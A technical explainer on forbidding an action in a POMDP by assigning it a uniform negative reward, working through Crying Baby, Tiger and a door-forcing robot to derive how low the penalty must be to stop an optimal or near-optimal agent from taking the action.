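# Forbidding an action in a POMDP by giving it a negative reward

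## POMDPs and what it means to forbid an action in one

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that must choose actions over time without seeing the full state of its world. The theory comes from operations research. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains it to artificial intelligence researchers using the example of a robot in a large office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes overshoots a turn, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner, so it can rarely be certain where it is. Factory process control, oil exploration and transport logistics raise similar problems.

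The designer of such an agent may want to forbid an action whatever the agent believes about its situation. In *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Behavioral Norms*, Nickles and Rettinger (2009) proposed writing this norm into the model by giving the action the same negative reward in every state. The proposal is simple, but judging it requires some understanding of how rewards affect what a POMDP agent does and what Nickles and Rettinger mean by "forbidden".

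### The parts of the model

Nickles and Rettinger define a POMDP as a tuple (S, A0, T, R, O, Ω). A small teaching problem, *Crying Baby*, illustrates each part. At each step, a caregiver must decide what to do with a baby whose hunger they cannot observe directly.

- S is the set of states. The baby is either hungry or sated.
- A0 is the set of atomic actions, that is, single elementary actions as opposed to sequences or combinations. The caregiver can feed the baby, sing to it or ignore it.
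- T is the transition function. T(σ, a, σ′) is the probability that the world ends up in state σ′ after the agent takes action a in state σ. Feeding always leaves the baby sated. If the caregiver sings or does nothing, a hungry baby stays hungry and a sated one becomes hungry with probability 0.1.
- Ω is the set of observations, which are crying and quiet.
- O is the observation function. O(σ′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state σ′. An ignored baby cries with probability 0.8 if it is hungry and 0.1 if it is sated.
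- R is the reward function. R(σ, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state σ. A hungry baby costs 10 whatever the caregiver does, feeding costs a further 5 and singing a further 0.5. Feeding a hungry baby therefore has a reward of −15, and ignoring a sated one has a reward of 0.

The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions. This is the Markov property in the model's name.

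The agent aims to maximise its expected return, which is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. In *Crying Baby*, γ is 0.9, so a penalty ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same penalty now. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the expected return also equals the expected sum of undiscounted rewards in a process that has a 1 − γ chance of stopping at every step.

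A POMDP has no separate category for actions that gather information, and it doesn't need one, because any action can both change the world and give the agent information about it. Singing changes the baby's state exactly as ignoring does, but a hungry baby cries when sung to with probability 0.9 and a sated baby never does, so a cry after a song shows that the baby is hungry. Banning an action may therefore also remove a source of information.

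### Beliefs and how the agent updates them

The agent cannot choose its action by the state, because it does not know the state. It chooses by its belief, written b, which is a probability distribution over the states. After taking action a and observing o, the agent computes a new belief b′ from the old one:

b′(σ′) = O(σ′, a, o) · Σ T(σ, a, σ′) b(σ) / Pr(o | b, a)

The sum over all states σ is the probability that the world has moved to σ′, before the agent takes the observation into account. The factor in front of the sum is the probability of the observation if the world is in σ′. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

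Suppose the caregiver has just fed the baby, so it is certainly sated, and then ignores it for one step and hears it cry. Before the cry, the probability that the baby is hungry is 0.1. The probability that it is hungry and cries is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the probability that it is sated and cries is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. After the cry, the probability of hunger is therefore 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 0.47. If the caregiver ignores the baby again and hears a second cry, the probability rises to about 0.90.

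The agent needs to carry forward only its belief. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the belief as a sufficient statistic, which means that once the agent has computed it properly, further detail about past actions and observations would add no information about the present state. A policy can therefore be a rule that specifies which action to take at each belief.

### What makes an action optimal

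The expected immediate reward of an action at a belief is the average of its rewards in the different states, weighted by how probable each state is:

r(b, a) = Σ b(σ) R(σ, a)

When the transition and observation probabilities are correct, the belief matches the true chances of being in each state, so r(b, a) is the true expected reward. Kaelbling and colleagues give this answer to the objection, which they raise themselves, that the agent seems to earn rewards merely for believing that things are going well. Their answer holds only to the extent that the model is accurate.

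The optimal value function V* gives the best expected return that the agent can obtain from each belief. Nickles and Rettinger define it by the usual recursive equation:

V*(b) = max over a ∈ A0 of [ r(b, a) + γ Σ Pr(o | b, a) V*(τ(b, a, o)) ]

In the equation, τ(b, a, o) is the updated belief, and the sum runs over all observations o. The value of a belief is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the beliefs that action may lead to, each weighted by the probability of the observations that lead to it. At each belief, an optimal policy takes an action that attains the maximum in the equation.

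For the caregiver who has heard one cry and puts the chance of hunger at 0.47, the two terms favour different actions. The table gives the expected return of feeding now and of ignoring now with one, two or three steps remaining, assuming the best possible choices afterwards.

| Steps remaining | Feed now | Ignore now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.71 | −4.71 |
| 2 | −9.71 | −9.42 |
| 3 | −10.52 | −12.71 |

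Feeding carries a penalty of 5 points, so it is worse by that amount on immediate reward alone. With three steps left, it is better by more than 2 points, because it ends the hunger that would otherwise bring a penalty of 10 points per step.

The same arithmetic applies to any action a designer penalizes. An optimal agent may still take the action if the rewards that follow are large enough. Changing an action's reward changes the optimal policy only if it changes which action has the highest expected return.

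The equation is hard to solve because there are infinitely many beliefs. For a finite number of steps, though, each conditional plan of action has a value that is linear in the belief, and V* at any belief is the largest of these values. Many exact solution methods rely on this structure.

### Norms in a dynamic logic

Nickles and Rettinger start from a knowledge base of norms rather than from rewards. They write the norms in PDeL, a deontic logic (a logic of obligation, permission and prohibition) that John-Jules Meyer introduced in 1988. PDeL builds on dynamic logic, a formal language for reasoning about what holds after an action. In dynamic logic, [α]φ means that φ is true after every performance of the action α.

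Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, his 2019 retrospective on the system, traces its central device to the logician Alan Ross Anderson. Anderson added a constant V to modal logic to stand for a bad state of affairs, and treated a proposition as forbidden when its truth implies V. His version had a number of undesirable consequences, and it did not clearly separate performing an action from a proposition's being true. Meyer kept the constant and made the actions explicit:

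Fα = [α]V

An action is forbidden in a state if V holds in every state to which performing it there can lead. Permission is the absence of prohibition, and an action is obligatory if not doing it is forbidden. (Nickles and Rettinger use the letter V both for this marker and, with a star, for the value function. The two have nothing to do with each other.)

Suppose V marks exactly the states in which the baby is hungry. When the baby is hungry, singing and ignoring are both forbidden, because each is certain to leave it hungry. Feeding is permitted, and it is also obligatory because every alternative is forbidden. When the baby is sated, ignoring it is permitted even though this leads to hunger one time in ten, because under the definition an action is forbidden only if every possible outcome is bad.

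Logicians have questioned this. The conference abstract *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics* compares Meyer's reading with a stricter one, which forbids an action if at least one way of performing it leads to a violation, and finds implausible theorems under both. Meyer reports a different complaint, which the hungry baby also illustrates. An action performed in a state that is already bad, and that leaves it bad, counts as forbidden even though it violates nothing new. Later researchers responded by comparing the states before and after the action, or by marking transitions as bad as well as states.

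Neither dispute is much of a problem for a ban on one atomic action in every state. If V holds after every performance of the action, it also holds after at least one, so the two readings agree. Performing the action is then the violation, whatever state the agent was in before.

### From the marker to a negative reward

Defining prohibition by a bad consequence suits a POMDP, which represents bad consequences as low rewards. Nickles and Rettinger give this as part of their reason for choosing PDeL. They argue that the marker reflects why an agent would observe a norm, and that it allows a direct mapping from the states of the logic to the more or less desirable states of the decision model. They assume a single agent that would be sanctioned for failing to observe its norms as far as it can, and they treat all norms as equally important. They also concede that their logic has only neutral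 and undesirable states, so it can express punishments but not rewards.

How natural the step is depends on what V means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* gives two readings of Anderson's constant: that there is a liability to sanction, and that some normative demand has been violated. On the first reading, a negative reward is almost a literal translation, since a sanction is a penalty that an agent can weigh. On the second, it is only a stand-in, because an agent that maximises its return will take the forbidden action whenever the benefits outweigh a finite penalty, and a designer who says that the agent must never take an action usually does not mean to allow this. Nickles and Rettinger plainly have the sanction in mind, since they include "intentional noncompliance" among the things that an agent planning under norms may decide on.

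A designer can attach a negative reward directly to a forbidden action, because the reward function takes the action as well as the state as its input. Marking states does not work well for a ban on an action. Suppose that the caregiver must never sing. V would have to hold after every song, including a song that leaves the baby sated. But feeding, which is allowed, also leaves the baby sated. To separate the two cases by marking states, the designer would have to add new states that record what the caregiver has just done.

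Nickles and Rettinger accordingly attach the cost to the action. Their rule, for what they call the simplest case, is:

if ⊨ Fa and a ∈ A0, then R(σ, a) = ϱ for every σ ∈ S

The symbol ⊨ with no state in front of it means that the prohibition holds in all states. The penalty ϱ is "some negative value" that replaces the reward the model previously assigned to the forbidden action f, so R(σ, f) = ϱ for every state σ. For the caregiver who must not sing, a ϱ of −20 would mean that singing earns a reward of −20 whether or not the baby is hungry.

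A POMDP cannot forbid an action by giving it no successor state. PDeL has a symbol for such an action, but in a POMDP the transition probabilities of every action must add up to 1, so every action must lead to some state.

### What the authors claim for the rule

Nickles and Rettinger propose either removing action sequences that lead to a state where V holds from the candidates for the optimal policy, or reducing the value of such states. They say only that this makes a policy that runs into a violation "more unlikely than otherwise (but not necessarily impossible)". The qualification matters most for the second option, which includes giving a negative reward. In their introduction, they present their work as a contribution on hard constraints, meaning constraints that nothing can overwrite, ignore or weaken, but a reduced reward does not meet that definition.

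Their argument for putting norms into the rewards is efficiency. They expect that building the norms into the decision model once, and letting the planner account for them along with everything else, will be much more efficient than having the agent consult its list of norms before each step. They offer no measurements to support this.

The paper is a thirteen-page extended abstract from *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, a Schloss Dagstuhl research seminar that ran from 15 to 20 March 2009. It contains no theorem about the rule and no experiment with it, and it says that it does not propose "directly implementable technical solutions". It does not specify how negative ϱ should be, and the value cannot be derived from the logic, because V either holds or does not and has no magnitude. Most of its discussion of norms concerns forbidden sequences of actions, for which it sketches several methods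 without testing any. It leaves to future research, among other things, a detailed theoretical and empirical comparison of ways to build norms into POMDPs and a study of how such constraints affect the algorithms that solve POMDPs.

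## Writing the prohibition into the reward function

Nickles and Rettinger's rule requires only one change to a POMDP, but it applies only to norms that cover a single atomic action and have no exceptions, such as "never sing to the baby". "Never sing to a sated baby" depends on the state, and "never sing twice in a row" concerns a sequence of actions, so both need other methods.

The wording of a norm does not always determine which actions to penalise, because models divide behaviour into actions in different ways. *Act-Then-Measure* (2023) deals with agents that can observe the state of their world by giving up some reward. Each action in its model pairs a control action, which affects the world, with a choice whether to measure. A ban on measuring, though worded as a ban on one action, therefore covers one pair for every control action.

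Because a norm without exceptions holds in every state, the designer also does not need to know which states of Nickles and Rettinger's logic correspond to which states of the POMDP. A norm that holds only in some states requires that information, which Nickles and Rettinger acknowledge they do not have.

### Entering the penalty

The designer then enters ϱ as the reward of the forbidden action f in every state. The solver pomdp-solve reads models from a text file, in a format that other programs have adopted. In this format, the following line gives singing a reward of −20 in *Crying Baby*:

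`R: sing : * : * : * -20.0`

The asterisks stand for every starting state, every resulting state and every observation.

According to *POMDP File Format*, the documentation for these files, if two lines set the same reward, the last one takes effect. If a line after the penalty set the reward of every action to −10 when the baby is hungry, it would cancel the penalty for singing, so the penalty belongs at the end of the file. The file also declares whether its numbers are rewards or costs, and in a file of costs the designer must enter the penalty as positive 20.

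The old rewards for singing need to be replaced with a penalty, not just deleted, because the solver treats any reward missing from the file as zero, which is the highest reward in *Crying Baby*.

### Leaving the transitions and observations alone

The designer should not change the transition or observation probabilities, because they describe what would happen if the agent took the action, and a ban does not alter that. If the caregiver sings despite the ban, it still needs the correct probabilities to update its belief.

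Some models also change the transitions. In *Configuration Lattices for Planar Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (2016), a robot that handles objects enters a special invalid state if it takes an infeasible action. It receives −1 for that action and −1 at every later step, whatever it does. Its return is therefore −1/(1 − γ), the lowest possible in that model, so an optimal policy never takes an infeasible action at a belief where another action has a higher expected return. This method suits actions that the robot cannot physically perform, because they have no real outcome to model. A forbidden action usually does have a real outcome, so sending the robot to an invalid state would make the model inaccurate.

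*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can work out a community's hidden rules, also keeps prohibited actions physically possible and punishes them only afterwards. In each test episode, the shortest route to the agent's goal breaks the rule, so an agent that ignores the rule will violate it.

A forbidden action can remain worth taking because it still changes the world and provides information. The Tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues use to explain POMDP policies, shows how. They first published it in 1994, according to R Documentation's *Tiger Problem POMDP Specification*. An agent faces two closed doors with a tiger behind one of them. Opening the tiger's door has a reward of −100, and opening the other has a reward of +10. Opening either door resets the problem, with the tiger equally likely to be behind each. The agent can instead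 listen, which has a reward of −1 wherever the tiger is. It hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85.

Listening therefore already has the same negative reward in every state, yet it is the optimal first action at every belief when the agent has two or three steps left.

A much larger penalty may not change this. Suppose the designer forbids listening by setting its reward to −80. The agent has two steps left, does not discount, and thinks the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. If it opens a door at random, its expected reward is (10 − 100)/2 = −45. The tiger's position is then random again, so opening a second door also has an expected reward of −45, for a total of −90. If the agent listens first, it receives −80 but can then open the door that is 85% likely to be safe. Opening that door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, for a total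 of −86.5. The optimal agent therefore listens, even though the immediate reward for listening is 35 points lower than the expected immediate reward for opening a door.

*Act-Then-Measure* also subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the agent measures, but for a different purpose. The agent is supposed to measure whenever the information is worth more than that amount. A uniform penalty for listening has the same mathematical form, so the reward function doesn't show whether the penalty is meant to forbid listening or to limit it to when the information is worth more than the penalty.

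### The same penalty at every belief

A uniform penalty does have one useful property. The expected immediate reward of the forbidden action is the same at every belief:

r(b, f) = Σ b(σ) R(σ, f) = Σ b(σ) ϱ = ϱ

The last step holds because the probabilities in a belief add up to 1. An agent that has no idea what state it is in expects the same penalty as one that knows.

A penalty that applies only in some states, however, is weighted by the probability the agent gives to those states. Opening the tiger's door has a reward of −100, but if the agent puts the probability of a tiger behind the left door at 0.1, the penalty contributes only −10 to the expected reward of opening it, which is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. Listening also has a reward of −1, so when the agent has only one decision left, it will open the left door once the probability falls below 0.1.

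For most actions, an inaccurate belief gives an inaccurate expected reward. The forbidden action has a reward of ϱ in every state, so the agent predicts its immediate reward correctly even when its belief is badly wrong. The agent may still misjudge what the forbidden action will lead to.

### How the penalty enters the value of a plan

Many exact solvers compare conditional plans, which Kaelbling and colleagues call policy trees. Each plan specifies a first action and then, for each possible observation, the plan to follow for the remaining steps. The solver represents each plan by a value vector, which lists the plan's expected return from each starting state.

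For a plan p that begins with f, the entry for state σ is:

α_p(σ) = ϱ + γ Σ T(σ, f, σ′) O(σ′, f, o) α_{p,o}(σ′)

The sum runs over all resulting states σ′ and observations o, and α_{p,o} is the value vector of the plan that the agent follows after observing o. The solver finds the plan's value at a belief by multiplying each entry by the probability of its state and adding the results.

The table gives the value vectors behind the two-step example, with listening at −80 and no discounting.

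| Plan | Tiger on left | Tiger on right | Value at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen, then open the door that seems safe | −86.5 | −86.5 | −86.5 |
| Open left, then open either door | −145 | −35 | −90 |
| Open right, then open either door | −35 | −145 | −90 |

The plan that starts with listening is best only when the probability that the tiger is on the left is between about 0.47 and 0.53. Outside that range, the agent is confident enough to do better by opening a door immediately. The immediate penalty for listening is the same at every belief, but the benefit shrinks as the agent becomes more certain where the tiger is.

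Since ϱ appears once at the start of every entry, lowering it by 10 lowers the whole vector by 10 unless f occurs again later in the plan. With listening at −90, the first plan is worth −96.5 at every belief. At each belief, one of the other two plans is now better, but neither is better everywhere, because opening the left door first is worth −145 if the tiger is behind it. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the general case, in which several plans together make another plan useless even though none of them beats it at every belief. The solver can then discard the useless plan, which is what a designer wants to happen to every plan that begins with f.

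A plan may also use f at a later step. The penalty in each value is then multiplied by a power of γ and by the probability that the agent reaches that step. This probability can differ between starting states, so a lower ϱ may reduce some entries of the vector more than others.

Nickles and Rettinger give a similar equation for policies in the form of finite-state machines, where an agent may take the same action many times. The equation for every node includes the reward function, so the agent receives the penalty each time it takes the forbidden action. The designer does not have to modify the solver.

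### When overwriting raises the reward

Nickles and Rettinger's rule replaces the forbidden action's reward with ϱ, so it raises the reward in any state where the old reward was lower than ϱ, although they describe the rule as reducing it.

Suppose that the designer of the Tiger problem forbids opening the left door and sets ϱ to −20. Let b be the probability that the tiger is behind that door. The original expected reward of opening it was:

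10(1 − b) − 100b = 10 − 110b

The original expected reward for opening the left door falls below −20 when b, the probability that the tiger is behind it, is greater than 30/110, or about 0.27. At every such belief, the intended penalty makes opening the left door more attractive. If the agent is certain that the tiger is there, the expected reward rises from −100 to −20.

When the agent can also listen and has only one decision left, the mistake does no harm, because the reward of −1 for listening is better than −20. The mistake matters when the agent must open a door. Under the original reward, it would open the left door only when b was below 0.5, but under the new reward it does so whenever b is below about 0.73. Between these two values, the ban causes the agent to open the forbidden door when it would otherwise have opened the permitted one.

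To avoid this, the designer can compare the old and new rewards. At belief b, overwriting lowers the expected immediate reward by:

r(b, f) − ϱ = Σ b(σ) [R(σ, f) − ϱ]

If the agent is certain of the state, only one term remains, so ϱ must be lower than the original reward in each state. That is also sufficient, because a weighted average of positive numbers is positive. The change therefore lowers the reward at every belief exactly when ϱ is below the lowest original reward of the forbidden action:

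ϱ < min over σ ∈ S of R(σ, f)

For the left door, ϱ must be below −100. Singing in *Crying Baby* originally has a reward of −10.5 if the baby is hungry and −0.5 if it is sated, so a ϱ of −20 is low enough to reduce both.

Meeting this condition ensures only that the change works in the intended direction. A reward of −80 for listening satisfies it, since the original reward was −1, yet the agent in the two-step example still listens. How much lower ϱ must be depends on what the agent can gain by taking the forbidden action.

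### Subtracting a fixed amount instead

A designer can avoid the problem by keeping the original reward and subtracting a positive amount d from it in every state:

R′(σ, f) = R(σ, f) − d

The expected reward then falls by exactly d at every belief. The table compares the two methods for opening the left door.

| Probability of tiger on left | Original | Overwritten with −20 | Overwritten with −120 | Reduced by 20 |
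|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −20 | −120 | −10 |
| 0.1 | −1 | −20 | −120 | −21 |
| 0.5 | −45 | −20 | −120 | −65 |
| 0.9 | −89 | −20 | −120 | −109 |
| 1 | −100 | −20 | −120 | −120 |

If the agent must open one of the doors, subtracting 20 from the reward for opening the left door narrows the range in which it does so from b below 0.5 to b below about 0.41, which is an improvement but doesn't forbid the action. Overwriting the reward with −120 stops the agent from opening the left door in this single decision, because even the worst outcome of opening the right door is −100.

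Researchers who teach agents to follow norms commonly subtract a penalty from the reward. Li and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty λ from the task reward for each step on which the agent violates the norm. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) adds a weighted normative reward, which is never positive, to the individual reward of an agent that can see the full state. If the normative reward is −1 for the forbidden action in every state and 0 for everything else, its weight corresponds to d. *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) uses the same additive form for agents that see only part of their surroundings.

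Subtraction also preserves the differences between violations. Overwriting the reward for opening the left door removes the model's only information about how bad it is to meet the tiger there. If the agent still opens the door, the immediate reward gives it no reason to choose a moment when the tiger is probably elsewhere. This matters whenever violations remain possible and some are much more harmful than others.

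The disadvantage of subtracting a penalty d is that the forbidden action can keep a positive reward. Subtracting 5 from the reward for opening the left door leaves +5 when the tiger is on the right. The same can happen in Mayoral-Macau and colleagues' game, in which agents collect apples and can donate them to a shared box. An agent that takes an apple from the box without justification gains 1 for the apple and loses 1 multiplied by the ethical weight, so it still makes an immediate gain if the weight is below 1. The new reward is negative in every state only if d exceeds the forbidden action's highest original reward.

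## Choosing how negative the reward must be

Nickles and Rettinger leave the size of the penalty ϱ to the designer. The right size depends on how much the agent could gain by breaking the norm, and a small delivery problem shows how to work that out.

A robot has three steps in which to deliver a parcel inside a building. The door in front of it is jammed with probability ½, and the robot cannot see whether it is. It has four actions:

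- Pushing the door costs 1 and shows whether it opens. A jammed door stays jammed.
- Taking a detour to another entrance costs 5 and always gets the robot inside.
- Forcing the door always works, but the norm forbids it. Its reward is ϱ.
- Delivering the parcel earns 10, but only once and only inside.

There is no discounting, so γ = 1. Only four plans are worth considering.

| Plan | Earned by other actions | Expected uses of force | Expected return |
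|---|---|---|---|
| Force the door at once | 10 | 1 | 10 + ϱ |
| Push, and force the door if it is jammed | 9 | ½ | 9 + ϱ/2 |
| Push, and take the detour if it is jammed | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Take the detour at once | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If ϱ is above −2, the robot's best plan is to force the door at once. Between −5 and −2, the best plan is to push first and force the door only if it is jammed. Below −5, the best plan is never to force it. At exactly −2 or −5, two plans tie.

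A designer who compares only the most obvious violation with compliance could easily choose too small a penalty. Forcing the door at once is worse than the best permitted plan whenever ϱ is below −3.5. But at ϱ = −4 the robot still pushes first and then forces the door if it is jammed, for an expected return of 7, so the penalty only halves the number of violations.

### Splitting the return

The expected return of any policy has the same form as the entries in the last column:

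V = G + ϱN

G is the expected discounted sum of the rewards for all actions other than f. N, the violation count, is the expected number of times the policy takes f, where a use t steps ahead counts as γ^t. In the door problem, N is the probability that the robot forces the door.

For a fixed policy, G and N do not depend on ϱ, because changing a reward changes neither the transitions nor the observations.

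Researchers use the same split for constrained POMDPs, in which a policy must keep an expected cost below a limit. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (2022) multiplies the cost above the limit by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the expected reward. If each use of f costs 1, all other actions cost 0, and the limit is 0, then the expected cost is N and λ is −ϱ.

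A designer can also subtract a fixed amount d from the old reward of f instead of overwriting it. The return is then the original return, including the old rewards for f, minus dN. Raising d affects the choice between policies in the same way as lowering ϱ.

### Why lowering the penalty value never increases violations

Take two penalty values, ϱ₁ and a lower one, ϱ₂. Let the first policy be optimal under ϱ₁, with G₁ and N₁, and let the second be optimal under ϱ₂, with G₂ and N₂. Each policy does at least as well as the other under its own penalty value:

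G₁ + ϱ₁N₁ ≥ G₂ + ϱ₁N₂

G₂ + ϱ₂N₂ ≥ G₁ + ϱ₂N₁

Adding the two inequalities cancels G₁ and G₂, and rearranging what remains gives:

(ϱ₁ − ϱ₂)(N₁ − N₂) ≥ 0

Since ϱ₁ is higher than ϱ₂, N₁ is at least as large as N₂. Lowering ϱ therefore never increases the violation count of an optimal policy. In the door problem, the count goes from 1 to ½ to 0.

The first inequality also shows that, when both penalty values are negative, G₂ is never higher than G₁. Each time a lower penalty changes the agent's behaviour, the agent loses some of its other rewards. In the door problem, these rewards fall from 10 to 9 to 6.5. Once the agent has stopped using f, lowering ϱ further does not reduce its other rewards.

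If at least one optimal policy avoids f at some penalty value, its violation count is 0, so every optimal policy at any lower penalty value also has a violation count of 0. A single threshold, ϱ*, therefore separates the penalty values that are low enough from the rest. At ϱ*, a policy that uses f can tie with one that doesn't, so ϱ has to be strictly lower than ϱ*.

The split also gives a formula for the threshold. Let G₀ be the best expected return that the agent can obtain without ever using f. A policy that does use f beats this if G + ϱN is greater than G₀, which means that ϱ is greater than (G₀ − G)/N. The threshold is the lowest value of this fraction over all policies that use f:

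ϱ* = min over policies with N > 0 of (G₀ − G)/N

The penalty must therefore exceed the largest gain per violation. Forcing the door at once gains 3.5 over the best permitted plan and uses force once. Forcing the door only when it is jammed gains 2.5 but uses force half as often, so it gains 5 per violation, and the threshold is −5.

Each policy's return is a straight line in ϱ with slope N, and the optimal return is the highest of these lines at each ϱ. The optimal return is therefore piecewise linear and convex in ϱ. *C-MCTS* (2023) uses this property to plan under cost limits when the agent can see the state. In the door problem, the optimal return bends at ϱ = −5 and ϱ = −2 and is flat below −5.

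### Testing the forbidden action one step at a time

Listing every policy is practical only in very small problems. The alternative is to compare actions at each belief. Taking f at belief b is worse than the best alternative when:

ϱ + γ Σ Pr(o | b, f) V*(τ(b, f, o)) < max over a ≠ f of [ r(b, a) + γ Σ Pr(o | b, a) V*(τ(b, a, o)) ]

This is awkward to use for choosing ϱ, because V* itself depends on ϱ. The designer can avoid the problem by solving the model once without f. Let V₀(b) be the best expected return from belief b for an agent that never uses f. The test then becomes:

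ϱ < V₀(b) − γ Σ Pr(o | b, f) V₀(τ(b, f, o))

If the inequality holds at every belief, no optimal policy uses f. This is because adding f to the available actions never changes the maximum, so V₀ also solves the full model's recursive equation. When γ is below 1, that equation has only one bounded solution, so V₀ equals V*. With a fixed number of steps, the same result follows by induction backwards from the last step.

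If ϱ is above the right-hand side at some belief, the agent gains by using f once at that belief and avoiding f afterwards. The threshold for an agent that might start from any belief is therefore the lowest value of the right-hand side over all beliefs. The threshold can be higher for an agent with a known starting belief, because beliefs it never reaches do not matter.

At the start of the door problem, V₀ is 6.5 and the robot can earn 10 after forcing the door, so the test gives −3.5. After a failed push, the robot must take the detour, so V₀ is 5. Forcing the door still leads to 10, so the test now gives −5. A designer who looks only at the starting belief will miss that the robot has the most to gain from forcing the door after it has learned that the door is jammed.

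In the two-step Tiger example, a reward of −80 did not stop the agent from listening, but −90 did. The test puts the threshold at −83.5, which is the expected reward for opening two doors blind (−90) minus that for opening one door after listening (−6.5). The threshold is the same for any larger number of steps, because listening once still takes the place of one blind choice and makes another informed.

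In *Crying Baby*, a designer can show without solving the model that a ϱ of −20 is low enough to forbid singing. Ignoring the baby never gives a reward below −10, so the immediate reward for singing is at least 10 points lower. The two actions affect the baby's hunger in the same way, so singing can make up the difference only by providing better information. That information is worth at most 5 points, because without it the caregiver can still feed the baby at the next step, which loses 5 points if the baby is sated.

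For a fixed number of steps, a computer can run the test on each plan that starts with f and then complies. The value of every plan is linear in the belief, so the computer can find the belief at which each plan compares best by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. But there may be a great many plans to check, and the designer has to solve the model first.

### A bound that needs only the range of rewards

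A cruder calculation does not require solving the model. Suppose that every reward for an action other than f lies between m and M, that γ is below 1, and that the agent acts indefinitely.

If the agent never uses f, the worst that can happen is that it receives m at every step. Its return is then m/(1 − γ). If it uses f now, it receives ϱ, and the best that can happen afterwards is that it receives M at every later step, for a return of ϱ + γM/(1 − γ). Further uses of f cannot improve on this, because ϱ is lower than M. The agent therefore never uses f if the second return is below the first:

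ϱ < (m − γM)/(1 − γ)

With m = 0 and M = 10, ϱ must be below −190 when γ is 0.95 and below −990 when γ is 0.99. To see why the bound depends on γ, γ can be read as the chance that the process continues after each step. After using f, the agent can then expect 19 further steps when γ is 0.95 and 99 when γ is 0.99. If f could raise the reward at each of those steps from 0 to 10, the agent would gain 190 in the first case and 990 in the second.

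The bound can be written in a second way that separates the two parts of the penalty:

ϱ < m − γ(M − m)/(1 − γ)

The first part makes f at least as bad as the worst permitted action, and the second cancels the largest advantage f could bring at later steps. When γ is close to 1, a penalty merely larger than any reward in the model covers only a small part of that advantage.

No higher number works for every model with the same m, M and γ. For example, a robot might earn 0 per step outside a building and 10 per step inside. It can enter only by forcing the door, and it then stays inside. With γ = 0.95, complying earns a discounted total of 0 and forcing the door earns ϱ + 190. If ϱ is −180, which is 18 times the size of the largest reward, the robot still gains 10 by forcing the door.

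When the agent has T steps and there is no discounting, the same reasoning gives:

ϱ < Tm − (T − 1)M

In the door problem, the permitted rewards range from m = −5 to M = 10, so the three-step bound is 3m − 2M = −35. The actual threshold is −5. The bound is much lower because it is calculated as if the robot would incur the detour penalty at every step if it complied, and deliver a parcel at both remaining steps if it didn't, neither of which can happen.

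The gap between the bound and the threshold can be much wider. For the caregiver in *Crying Baby*, m is −15 and M is 0, so the bound is −150, although −20 is enough. In the Tiger problem without discounting, the bound for listening is −210 with two steps and −1,090 with ten, while the threshold stays at −83.5. The bound falls with each extra step because it allows for the agent benefiting from f in every remaining step, but listening helps only until the agent next opens a door.

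A designer who knows more about the model can improve the bound. They can replace m/(1 − γ) with the return of any policy that never uses f, and M/(1 − γ) with any upper limit on what the agent could earn after using f, such as the best return of an agent that sees the state. For the robot outside the door, taking the detour guarantees 5 as long as it has time to deliver, and no plan can earn more than 10 after forcing the door, so any ϱ below −5 works.

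The crude bound does not depend on the transition or observation probabilities, so it still holds if the designer has estimated them badly. The exact threshold from the one-step test is correct only for the model that the designer solved.

If the designer subtracts d from the old reward of f instead of overwriting it, the new reward must be below the bound in every state. This holds if d is greater than the highest old reward of f minus the bound. For example, if forcing a door had a reward of at most 4 and the bound is −190, d must be greater than 194.

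### Policies that are only nearly optimal

Solvers often return a policy that is only close to optimal, and such a policy may use f even when ϱ is below the threshold. The split of the return also gives a bound on how often it can use f.

Suppose that ϱ is below ϱ* and a policy's expected return is within ε of optimal. The optimal return is G₀, since no optimal policy uses f, so:

G + ϱN ≥ G₀ − ε

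At the threshold itself, complying is still optimal, so the same policy cannot earn more than G₀ there:

G + ϱ*N ≤ G₀

Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives (ϱ* − ϱ)N ≤ ε, and therefore:

N ≤ ε/(ϱ* − ϱ)

If ϱ is −6 in the door problem, the policy of pushing first and forcing the door if it is jammed has an expected return of 6. This is 0.5 below the optimum, so a solver with an error of 0.5 could return that policy, and the robot would force the door in half of its runs. The formula gives the same figure, 0.5/1 = ½. If ϱ is −55 and the error is the same, the robot would force the door in at most 1 run in 100.

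A margin below the threshold therefore matters, even though it doesn't change the optimal policies. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a version of this rule in which the violation is at most twice the error divided by the penalty weight, provided that the penalty weight is at least twice the critical weight. For a forbidden action with a negative threshold ϱ*, this means that N ≤ 2ε/|ϱ| whenever ϱ ≤ 2ϱ*.

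Lowering ϱ further helps only if ε stays the same, but ε may grow with the penalty. Suppose a solver's error is 1% of the size of the penalty. In the door problem, a ϱ of −105 limits N to 0.0105, and a ϱ of −1,005 limits it to 0.01005. Making the penalty almost ten times as large barely lowers the limit on violations, but it raises the error from about 1 to about 10. Since the optimal return is only 6.5, a policy within 10 of optimal may not deliver the parcel at all.

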